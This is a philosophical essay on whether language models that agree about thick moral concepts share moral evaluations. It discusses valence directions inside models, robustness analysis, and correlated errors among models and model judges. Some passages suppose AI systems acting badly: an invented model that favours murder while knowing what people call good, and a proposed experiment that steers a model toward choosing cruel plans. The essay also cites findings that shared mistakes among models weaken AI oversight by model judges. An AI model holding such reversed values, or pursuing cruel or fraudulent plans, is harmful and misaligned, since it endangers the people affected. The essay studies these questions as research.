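Separabilists, including Hare and Blackburn, think a thick concept has two parts that we can in principle separate. On the simplest version, "cruel" combines a description, perhaps "deliberately causing suffering", with the evaluation "bad". Two models could then share the description and pick out exactly the same acts, while only one evaluated those acts negatively. Blackburn thinks we need this separation to criticise thick concepts. On his account, men who call adult women "cute" respond with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object to this, we have to distinguish the appearance from the response.

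John McDowell doubts that a description free of evaluation could pick out the acts we call cruel. He argues that an outsider who didn't understand a community's moral outlook couldn't work out how its members would apply their moral words to new cases. Mocking a stammer can be cruel, and so can staying silent when someone begs for reassurance, or giving a dying man false hope. It is hard to say what these acts have in common without relying on our understanding of cruelty.

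The shapelessness thesis generalises this idea. It holds that the acts an evaluative concept covers share no real similarity that we could state in non-evaluative terms, including any we might discover later, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Inseparabilists such as McDowell, Williams and Jonathan Dancy think that thick concepts cannot be divided into descriptive and evaluative parts.

If inseparabilists are right, two models that reliably classify new acts as cruel must also understand the evaluation involved. This is compatible with a language model sorting new cases well without caring about cruelty. Unlike McDowell's outsider, the model has learned from text full of insiders praising and blaming, and McDowell's argument requires only that one understand the outlook, not that one share it. An anthropologist, for example, can learn purity rules without accepting them. So even on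 this view, two models could agree about cruelty because both understand how people evaluate it.

Williams did not think that agreement on thick concepts leads to agreement on thin ones either. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members never reflect on their practices and have only thick concepts. They might know that an act was dishonourable without having any concept of good or bad. He thought that thin judgments come with reflection, and that reflection may lead people to abandon a thick concept.

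Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka have shown how a separabilist can accept much of McDowell's argument. On their 2009 analysis, an act is courageous if it is good and involves accepting harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and if any act that involves this is good because of it. The analysis has distinct parts, but applying it requires deciding which goals are good. For example, whether a man who runs into a burning house to save his stamp collection is courageous depends partly on how much the stamps are worth.

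On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, two models that agreed about courage across many such cases would probably also agree on which goals are worth a risk. This helps the realist more than Williams's view does, because judgments about which goals are good are thin judgments. But a model that only predicts how people use "courageous" needs only information about which goals people think are worth a risk.

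### Using "lewd" without disapproving

Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks that the evaluation thick words convey comes from how people use them, not from what they mean. His best evidence comes from words like "chaste". People who reject the sexual morality behind the word can usually tell whom others would call chaste, but they are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste". They are just as reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither sentence attributes chastity to her. If the praise were part of what "chaste" means, denying that Isolde is chaste should not convey it. Väyrynen concludes that the praise is something speakers normally take for granted when they use the word.

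Speakers can also use a word like "lewd" without its usual evaluation. In an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, someone says a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hopes next year's will be. This speaker seems to apply "lewd" to the same things as someone who disapproves of lewdness, but wants more of them.

If Väyrynen is right, two models could classify every act of cruelty alike, and capture the full meaning of the word, without either representing cruelty as bad. Showing that they shared the evaluation would require separate evidence. A model trained on Victorian sermons and one trained on today's web might pick out the same dances as lewd, although only the Victorian preachers considered lewdness a fault.

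Brent Kyle defends the more common view that evaluation is part of the meaning of words like "chaste". On this view, people who think nothing is good simply for showing sexual restraint should conclude that nobody is chaste. They avoid asking whether Isolde is chaste because the question suggests that she might be. When they sort others into chaste and unchaste, they would be using the word in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense, to mean "what people call chaste". Two models that agree on who is chaste would then be agreeing about whom people call chaste, and there might be no chaste people.

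### What speakers can take back

Because much of this dispute is about ordinary language, experiments can help. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that a few are left, but can add that they may have eaten them all. Someone who says that Tom is a bachelor can't deny that he is unmarried without contradicting themselves. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested whether speakers can deny the evaluation in a thick term without contradiction. In one of their sentences, a speaker calls Amy's behaviour rude but denies saying anything negative about it. The 779 participants rated how far such speakers contradicted themselves, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

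| What the speaker takes back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning, such as a couch being furniture | 7.33 |
| Criticism in a negative thick term for behaviour | 7.29 |
| Praise in a positive thick term for behaviour | 5.98 |
| A general suggestion, such as "some" suggesting "not all" | 3.04 |
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | 2.70 |

For behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05, about the same as calling something a couch but denying that it is furniture, while "courageous" scored 5.38 and "honest" 5.12. This suggests that agreement on whether an act is good or bad follows more reliably from agreeing that it is cruel than from agreeing that it is brave. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but not someone being cruel for the right reasons. They admit that this explanation fits poorly with the ratings of character. An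 honest character should be good on the whole even if honesty sometimes does harm, yet the evaluation was still easier to take back for positive terms when they described character.

The difference between praise and criticism may not be general. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) used the same kind of test, along with word associations and other measures, on English, Dutch and Italian terms, and found no reliable difference between positive and negative ones. It did find that thick terms behave differently from descriptive terms that feel about as positive or negative, so what sets thick terms apart is more than how pleasant or unpleasant they sound.

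Willemsen and Reuter think their results favour the view that evaluation is part of the meaning. But they describe Väyrynen as holding that thick terms merely suggest an evaluation, in the way "some" suggests "not all". He rejects that comparison because people can't bluntly take the evaluation back, so his view would also predict the high ratings. Willemsen and Reuter also left out terms connected with religion and sexual morality, because not everyone shares the evaluations those terms carry. Väyrynen's case rests mainly on these terms, so an experiment with "lewd" and sentences like the one about the carnival would be a better test of his view.

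A model can learn from text alone which words people use to evaluate. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen found that "truly" and "really" often highlight the evaluative side of an adjective. They used this to distinguish words like "courageous" from descriptive words like "narrow" and from words like "sunny", which only have pleasant associations. So a model's knowledge of which words express praise or blame is not evidence that the model itself praises or blames anything.

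### Looking for the split inside a model

Researchers have found a general dimension from good to bad in many language models. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, placed 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, using directions they made from pairs of opposites. In two Llama models, the words' positions correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.8 on the best scales and more than 0.3 on the worst. The largest dimension was evaluation (good to bad), as in psychologists' surveys since the 1950s. Two Qwen models gave similar results.

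This dimension covers much more than morality, since vacations and puppies are good too. Some models also mix up different kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) rewrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds with varying numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop as −3.77. Closed models did not show this confusion to a significant degree.

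Description and evaluation also affect each other inside models. When Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted a word's vector along one scale, the model's ratings of the word on other scales also shifted, roughly in proportion to how closely those scales' directions aligned with the first. Moving "piano" toward "beautiful", for example, should also raise its rating for softness. This doesn't establish inseparabilism, because two directions can overlap without being inseparable. Any vector, including one for cruelty, can be split into a part along the good–bad direction and a remainder. The philosophical question is whether the remainder alone would be enough to pick out cruel acts.

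Researchers could test this by removing the good–bad direction from a model's vectors and training a probe to tell cruel acts from acts that are painful but kind, such as setting a broken bone. If the probe still worked on new cases, separabilists could say that description was enough to identify cruelty. But removing one direction may leave most of the evaluation in place. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) tried something similar with positive and negative film reviews in Qwen3-4B. When the researchers removed the model's valence direction and retrained the probe, its score fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An inseparabilist could therefore reply that the vectors in the cruelty test still contained evaluation after the good–bad direction was removed.

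The location of the direction is also uncertain. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) recovered valence in two open models, but not along a consistent axis from layer to layer. The evidence that different models share the direction is also weaker than it looks. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* compared 14 language models and found a strong match with a behavioural measure of valence in seven, but six of those seven are different sizes of Qwen3. In three older, smaller models, the researchers could not detect it.

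### One kernel, two opposite evaluations

Even if two models had a clear evaluative axis, comparing their kernels (the tables of similarities between inputs) could not show whether they evaluated things the same way. In this invented example, each model encodes three acts with two numbers. The first records whether the act takes something or someone away, as rescue and theft do. The second is evaluative, and in both models a higher number means a more favourable evaluation.

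| Act | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Theft | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Murder | (0, −3) | (0, 3) |

Model A ranks rescue highest, and model B ranks murder highest. The inner product of rescue and theft is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 in model A and 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1 in model B. In both models, the inner product is −6 for rescue and murder and 3 for theft and murder. Each act's inner product with itself is also the same in both models. These values match because reversing the sign of both numbers in a product doesn't change the product. The two kernels are therefore identical, so CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap would all show a perfect match.

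Adding the word "good" to the table helps only a little. Suppose model A encodes it as (0, 1), so that its inner product with rescue is 2. If model B also uses (0, 1), its inner product with rescue is −2, and the kernels differ. But if model B encodes "good" as (0, −1), the kernels match. Model B then associates "good" with rescue, as people do, but still favours murder, like a person who knows what others call good and prefers the opposite. Comparing the angles between concept directions has the same limitation, because reversing an axis leaves them unchanged.

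Cho and colleagues carried out a reversal of this kind in real models. They found the direction from harmful to virtuous acts and moved each of the model's vectors to the opposite side of zero along it, at the same distance. This reflection leaves every inner product at that layer unchanged, but it changed the model's behaviour. When they flipped the vectors in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between its moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

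If the model's ratings had depended only on that axis, the flip should have reversed them and made the correlation negative. The ratings still broadly matched people's, which suggests that the model also encodes morality along other directions, or that later layers can partly undo the change. Real models are therefore harder to reverse than the two-number example suggests. But the experiment confirms that vectors with the same kernel can lead to different moral ratings.

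### What use can settle

A defender of kernel comparisons can reply that a coordinate alone doesn't determine which end of its axis is the good end. That depends on how the rest of the model uses the coordinate, so we could tell models A and B apart by comparing their recommendations. This reply is sound, and researchers already fix the direction of such axes by looking at outputs.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked models whether they supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the direction along which the models' vectors varied most. The sign of such a direction is arbitrary, so they chose the one that went with "support". Adding the direction to a model's vectors made the model more supportive, and subtracting it made the model less so. This worked in all eight models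 they tested.

In a simpler check that used only outputs, *Negative Before Positive* (2026) found that three models responded in the right direction to good and bad news on 79% to 95% of prompts.

How a model uses an axis can show which end leads to approving answers. It is less clear whether this shows that the model evaluates or only that it knows how people evaluate. The axis that Lu and colleagues found also changed the models' answers when they classified news headlines as positive or negative, which a model can do without being for or against anything. In Qwen2.5-14B, projections onto the axis also correlated at 0.995 with projections onto a direction separating true from false statements about alphabetical order. Saying that "a" comes before "b" expresses no moral approval. The axis seems closer to a general "yes", which a model could use either to endorse a moral claim or to confirm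 that most people would endorse it.

Evidence about what guides a model's actions when nobody asks for a judgment would be more useful. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's own work is going well. The direction distinguished text from before and after the model met a criterion, even for criteria the researchers had not used to find it. Pushing the model's output along this direction makes words such as "go further" more likely, which suggests the direction may encourage the model to continue. This is closer to evaluation than reporting other people's opinions is, but it isn't moral evaluation, because a model could be making good progress on a fraud.

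Researchers could combine the two kinds of study by giving a model a task that is easier to complete by being cruel, without mentioning cruelty or asking for a moral opinion. If cruel plans scored lower on the progress axis than equally effective harmless ones, and reversing that difference made the model choose cruel plans more often, then cruelty would count against a plan in the model's decisions. Two models that passed this test would share an aversion to cruelty as well as a way of classifying it. If both recognised cruel plans equally well but only one avoided them, they would agree on what is cruel without agreeing on what to do.

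## How much should agreement among similar learners count?

Suppose twenty language models passed such a test by avoiding cruel plans, although nobody had mentioned cruelty. Their agreement would be impressive if they had learned this independently, but if they all learned from the same web pages by the same method, they might be closer to one model counted twenty times. Robustness analysis means judging a result by whether it still holds when the methods that produced it change. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how much trust a result deserves when it does.

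### Independent lies

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the population biologist Richard Levins (1966) worried about mathematical models that are all false because they simplify so heavily. A biologist who derives a result from one of them can't tell whether it comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they give similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification, which Levins summarized as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

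For example, three quite different models implied that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. By contrast, the claim that species with faster natural growth have smaller average populations follows from the standard equation for population growth, but adding one term for deaths from outside predators can reverse it.

In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt explained the appeal of agreement with a calculation. If each of *n* methods fails with probability *p*, and they fail independently, the probability that they all fail is *pⁿ*. Three methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in a thousand.

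Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models cannot be independent, because his method requires them to share a biological assumption. The models may agree only because of that assumption. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that if we know at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if every model is false, or we have no idea whether any is true, a shared implication is no evidence, and Levins's models were all false. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins answered that biologists still rely on observation, both when they choose the shared assumption and when they test what follows from it.

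*Robustness Analysis* (Michael Weisberg, 2006) defends the method by limiting what it is supposed to establish. Ecologists have many models of predators and prey, and in a wide range of them a pesticide that kills both raises the ratio of prey to predators. This holds in the simplest model and still holds when modellers limit how many prey the environment can support and how much each predator can eat, although the first limit alone removes the simple model's endless regular cycles. Weisberg thinks that the agreement helps to identify a conditional: other things being equal, a pesticide will have this effect if the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The agreement doesn't settle whether real animals meet the condition. Our confidence that equations like these can describe animals at all comes from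 past success with them, not from the agreement.

For language models, the matching conditional might be that if networks learn to predict enough human writing, they will all arrange moral concepts in roughly the same way. Agreement among many network designs could support this. Part of Orzack and Sober's complaint also doesn't apply to learners, because each has processed a great deal of data, whereas a set of equations has processed none. But human writing plays the role of Levins's shared assumption here, so the networks' agreement can't show whether moral facts helped produce that writing.

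### When climate models agree

Climate science offers the closest parallel, because separate research groups build large models that rely on much of the same physics and many of the same observations. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) asked when agreement among models has special significance, and whether the climate models of the time met those conditions. Parker concluded that when the models agree on an interesting hypothesis about the future climate, none of the arguments examined shows that the hypothesis is likely to be true, or even that scientists should be significantly more confident in it. A systematic error could produce the same agreement, as *Robustness of climate models* explains.

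The philosopher Corey Dethier describes Parker's conclusion as the apparent consensus. Dethier blames the reliance on agreement rather than the models, and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative. Elisabeth Lloyd is more hopeful about agreement itself. Lloyd thinks it can confirm a hypothesis if the models also match the observed climate and there is independent evidence for what goes into them.

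The moral case lacks a check that Lloyd's conditions require. Climate modellers can compare their models with thermometer readings, but there is no such record of moral facts.

### Ten witnesses, or one witness ten times

Suppose ten witnesses each report that a claim is true, and each report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the witnesses are independent, we multiply the ten ratios to get 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 91%. If nine of them are repeating the first, the combined ratio is still 2, and the probability rises only to about 2%.

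We rarely know which case we are in, and even a slight suspicion of copying does great damage. Say that an independent witness makes the report with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, and that there is a 10% chance that all ten are repeating a single source. The combined ratio is then

(0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 4.4.

Ten witnesses judging independently would almost never all support a false claim, but they easily could if they had copied. So if all ten do support a false claim, they almost certainly copied. Here, a one-in-ten chance of copying cuts the weight of the evidence from 1,024 to less than 5.

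Models are neither fully independent nor exact copies, and statisticians have a formula for cases in between. Suppose *n* models estimate something, each with the same typical error, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. Averaging the models then reduces the error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models would. For twenty models with *r* = 0.8, this is 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2. Adding more hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 here. If each model alone were worth a ratio of 2, all twenty together would be worth roughly 2.4, compared with more than a million if they were independent.

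The *r* in this formula is the correlation between errors, not between answers. Two models that are always right give identical answers but share no errors. Measuring *r* therefore requires knowing the correct answers, and realists and anti-realists disagree about whether moral questions have them. Researchers have measured *r* mostly on questions of fact, language and preference.

### How often models make the same mistakes

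Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and a set of 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a harder set with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. These random baselines are probably too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture.

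Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. They corrected for accuracy and compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers.

Huh and colleagues predicted that models would grow more similar as they converge on reality. That convergence should lead models to share truths, but it doesn't obviously explain why their errors would also become more similar. One possible explanation is that answer keys contain errors. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "mistakes" may be questions they answered correctly but the key has wrong.

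Several newer studies calculate how many independent models a group is equivalent to. Most of them test "judges", models that grade other models' answers or choose the better of two. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open models with leading commercial ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures copies of the same model, which gives a useful baseline for comparison.

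| Group | Error correlation | Independent models it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three, judging which answer is safer (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Ten copies of one model, making forecasts | 0.68 | 1.4 |

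By this measure, three leading models from different companies are thus close to being copies of one another, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Human annotators did better in Kohli's study, at 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, it matched the human majority 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

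The worked example's correlation of 0.8 is also plausible. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But these correlations overstate the extent to which the models share faults. If three excellent forecasters each give a 60% chance of rain and the day stays dry, they all make the same error without sharing a fault.

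*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises the more general objection that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Jo and colleagues used a method from psychological testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then looked for similarity that these didn't explain. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

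But the method estimates difficulty from the models themselves. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will count as hard, and the results won't show the blind spot. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have little in common. Their similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models.

One way around this is to measure difficulty without using the models under test. Kohli used disagreement among people, which explained only 7% of the gap between the judges' accuracy and that expected of independent judges on the main dataset. When Hossain and colleagues accounted for difficulty using the small open models, the correlation among the leading models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. On safety questions it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Difficulty explains little of the shared error in these cases.

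*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of what models know about writing systems, found that four models knew different scripts well but misjudged the same features in the same direction, with rank correlations of about 0.9. A sceptic about moral convergence would suspect this kind of pattern, because gaps in the record the models all learned from could give them a common bias even if none had copied another's answers.

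For moral verdicts, we have measured how often models agree, but not how correlated their errors are. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models from different companies agreed with one another on 91% of verdicts, while human annotators agreed with one another on 88%. We could treat the human majority as the answer key and compute an error correlation from the cases where models depart from it. Applied to the writings of a slaveholding society, however, this method would score every model that endorsed slavery as correct.

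### More pollen, or a piece of the Sphinx

Even when learners are highly correlated, a new one can add useful evidence, depending on how it differs from the others. Jonah Schupbach illustrates this in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) with an episode from physics. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains in water kept jiggling. He first suspected something peculiar to that plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, which also moved, so the cause could not be a vital force in living things. The motion continued when further experiments changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin could argue that the only remaining explanation was invisible movement within the liquid.

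Most of these experiments used the same kind of set-up, so a fault that spoiled one would probably have spoiled the next, and they were not independent in Wimsatt's sense. Schupbach argues that they were still different in the way that matters, because each could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. On his account, a new test helps us choose between an explanation and its rival if the explanation strongly predicts that the result will appear again and the rival strongly predicts that it won't. By that standard, testing one piece of stone is far more useful than testing a fiftieth species of pollen, which would add almost nothing.

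Testing another web-trained model adds little evidence about why moral concepts match across models. The table below uses invented numbers to compare three possible explanations for a match across several such models. Under all three, a new company's web-trained model has a 90% chance of matching too. But if shared text is the explanation, models trained on two literatures that never influenced each other have only a 5% chance of matching.

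| Explanation of the match | At first | After another web-trained model matches | After models of separate literatures match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Shared human psychology | 30% | 30% | 57% |
| Moral facts | 20% | 20% | 38% |

The first test leaves the probabilities unchanged. The second nearly eliminates shared text as an explanation and almost doubles the probabilities of both moral facts and shared psychology, so shared psychology is still more probable by three to two. Schupbach shows that eliminating a rival supports the favoured explanation more when the rival was plausible and fitted the earlier evidence well. But any other explanation that predicted the new result gains support too. A realist therefore needs a test for which moral facts and human psychology predict different results.

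The table treats the explanations as exclusive, although people could share a psychology and there could also be moral facts. Schupbach allows for this. Two explanations can both be true and still compete if, once we accept one, the result gives us no reason to accept the other. Harman challenges moral realism in this way, arguing that upbringing and psychology already explain our moral judgments. A naturalist like Boyd would deny that psychology and moral facts compete as explanations, because he thinks our psychology responds to real human goods.

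Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreeing methods are models. A separate problem arises in experiments on learners. Suppose that shared text and shared architecture are each enough to make moral concepts match. Researchers who change only the architecture will still find a match, and so will those who change only the text. Each group might wrongly rule out the factor it changed, because the other factor would still produce the match. To avoid this mistake, they would have to change both at once.

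### Six ways to vary the learners

Schupbach's account suggests asking which rival explanation each possible change could rule out. The table lists six changes. "Match" means that the new learners arrange moral concepts, or judge moral cases, the way today's models do.

| What changes | Rival it could exclude | What researchers have tried | What each result would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformers organise any text this way | Mamba, a different design, on general questions | Match: all other explanations equally. No match: architecture |
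| Laboratory | One company's methods produce the match | Many comparisons, including moral verdicts | Match: all other explanations equally. No match: developers' choices |
| Language | The models learned from the same texts | Separate English, French and Chinese models, on one story | Match: shared psychology or realism. No match: local moral practice |
| Historical period | The models repeat present-day opinion | Talkie and GPT-5.5, on 12 survey questions | Match against the period's majority: realism, or criticism already in the old texts. No match, in line with the majority: moral practice |
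| Modality (images or video without words) | The models learned only the vocabulary of praise and blame | Vision and language models, mostly on non-moral concepts | Match on cruelty: naturalism, or shared human interests. No match on bribery: no view |
| No human moral text | People's writing supplies the concepts | Proposals in forum posts | Match only where cooperation pays: the cooperation explanation. Match even where it is costly: naturalism. No match: moral practice or psychology |

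The first two changes are the easiest to make and the least informative. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied. Changing laboratories may achieve even less. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. Models from different companies can also be connected in ways that aren't public. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although there was no publicly stated link between them.

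Morality may be an exception, because companies deliberately shape their models' moral answers, and Kirgis found that different companies' models weigh the moral foundations differently. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral scores across countries and topics and found that some models took distinctly different stances from the rest. Models from different laboratories could therefore share most of their factual errors and still differ on loyalty or authority. Such differences would suggest that later training can override what the models learned from shared text.

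The language test needs models that learned from different texts, as Talkie did. Translating the questions is not enough, because a model that answers in six languages is still one learner with one training history. The same is true of a modern model that researchers ask to write like a Victorian.

The images test should use a concept that pictures can show, such as cruelty, because a mismatch on one they can't show, such as bribery, would be uninformative. Even then, if a model learned from people's videos, its training data would reflect their choices of what to film. Using cameras that record continuously, without anyone choosing what to film, would remove much of that influence.

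Robert Brown ruled out life as the cause of the motion he saw in pollen particles by finding the same motion in powdered stone. The closest equivalent here would be to test learners trained without human moral text. If agreement comes only from shared text or inherited human attitudes, we should expect no match in these learners, provided that their designers did not build those attitudes into the rewards. A match could still arise because cooperation pays, so the experiment would also have to vary whether it does. As with Brown's powders, the learners could be alike in most other respects, as long as researchers varied the factors that the rival explanations depend on.

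A failure to match can be informative too. Biologists once saw bag-shaped structures, which they called mesosomes, in electron microscope images of bacteria. The structures appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample, so biologists concluded that the preparation was creating them. If models matched on moral concepts only when they had learned from the modern web, we would have a similar reason to suspect that the web was producing the match.

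However, the most unusual learners will often be the weakest. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent models, up from 1.9. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, compared with about nine-tenths for the leading ones. A model trained on a few thousand old books might likewise disagree with modern models about betrayal because it has learned too little in general. Researchers could check this by testing it on non-moral concepts that have changed little since the books appeared, such as weather, kinship and illness. If it matched modern models on those but differed on betrayal, lack of skill would no longer explain the difference.
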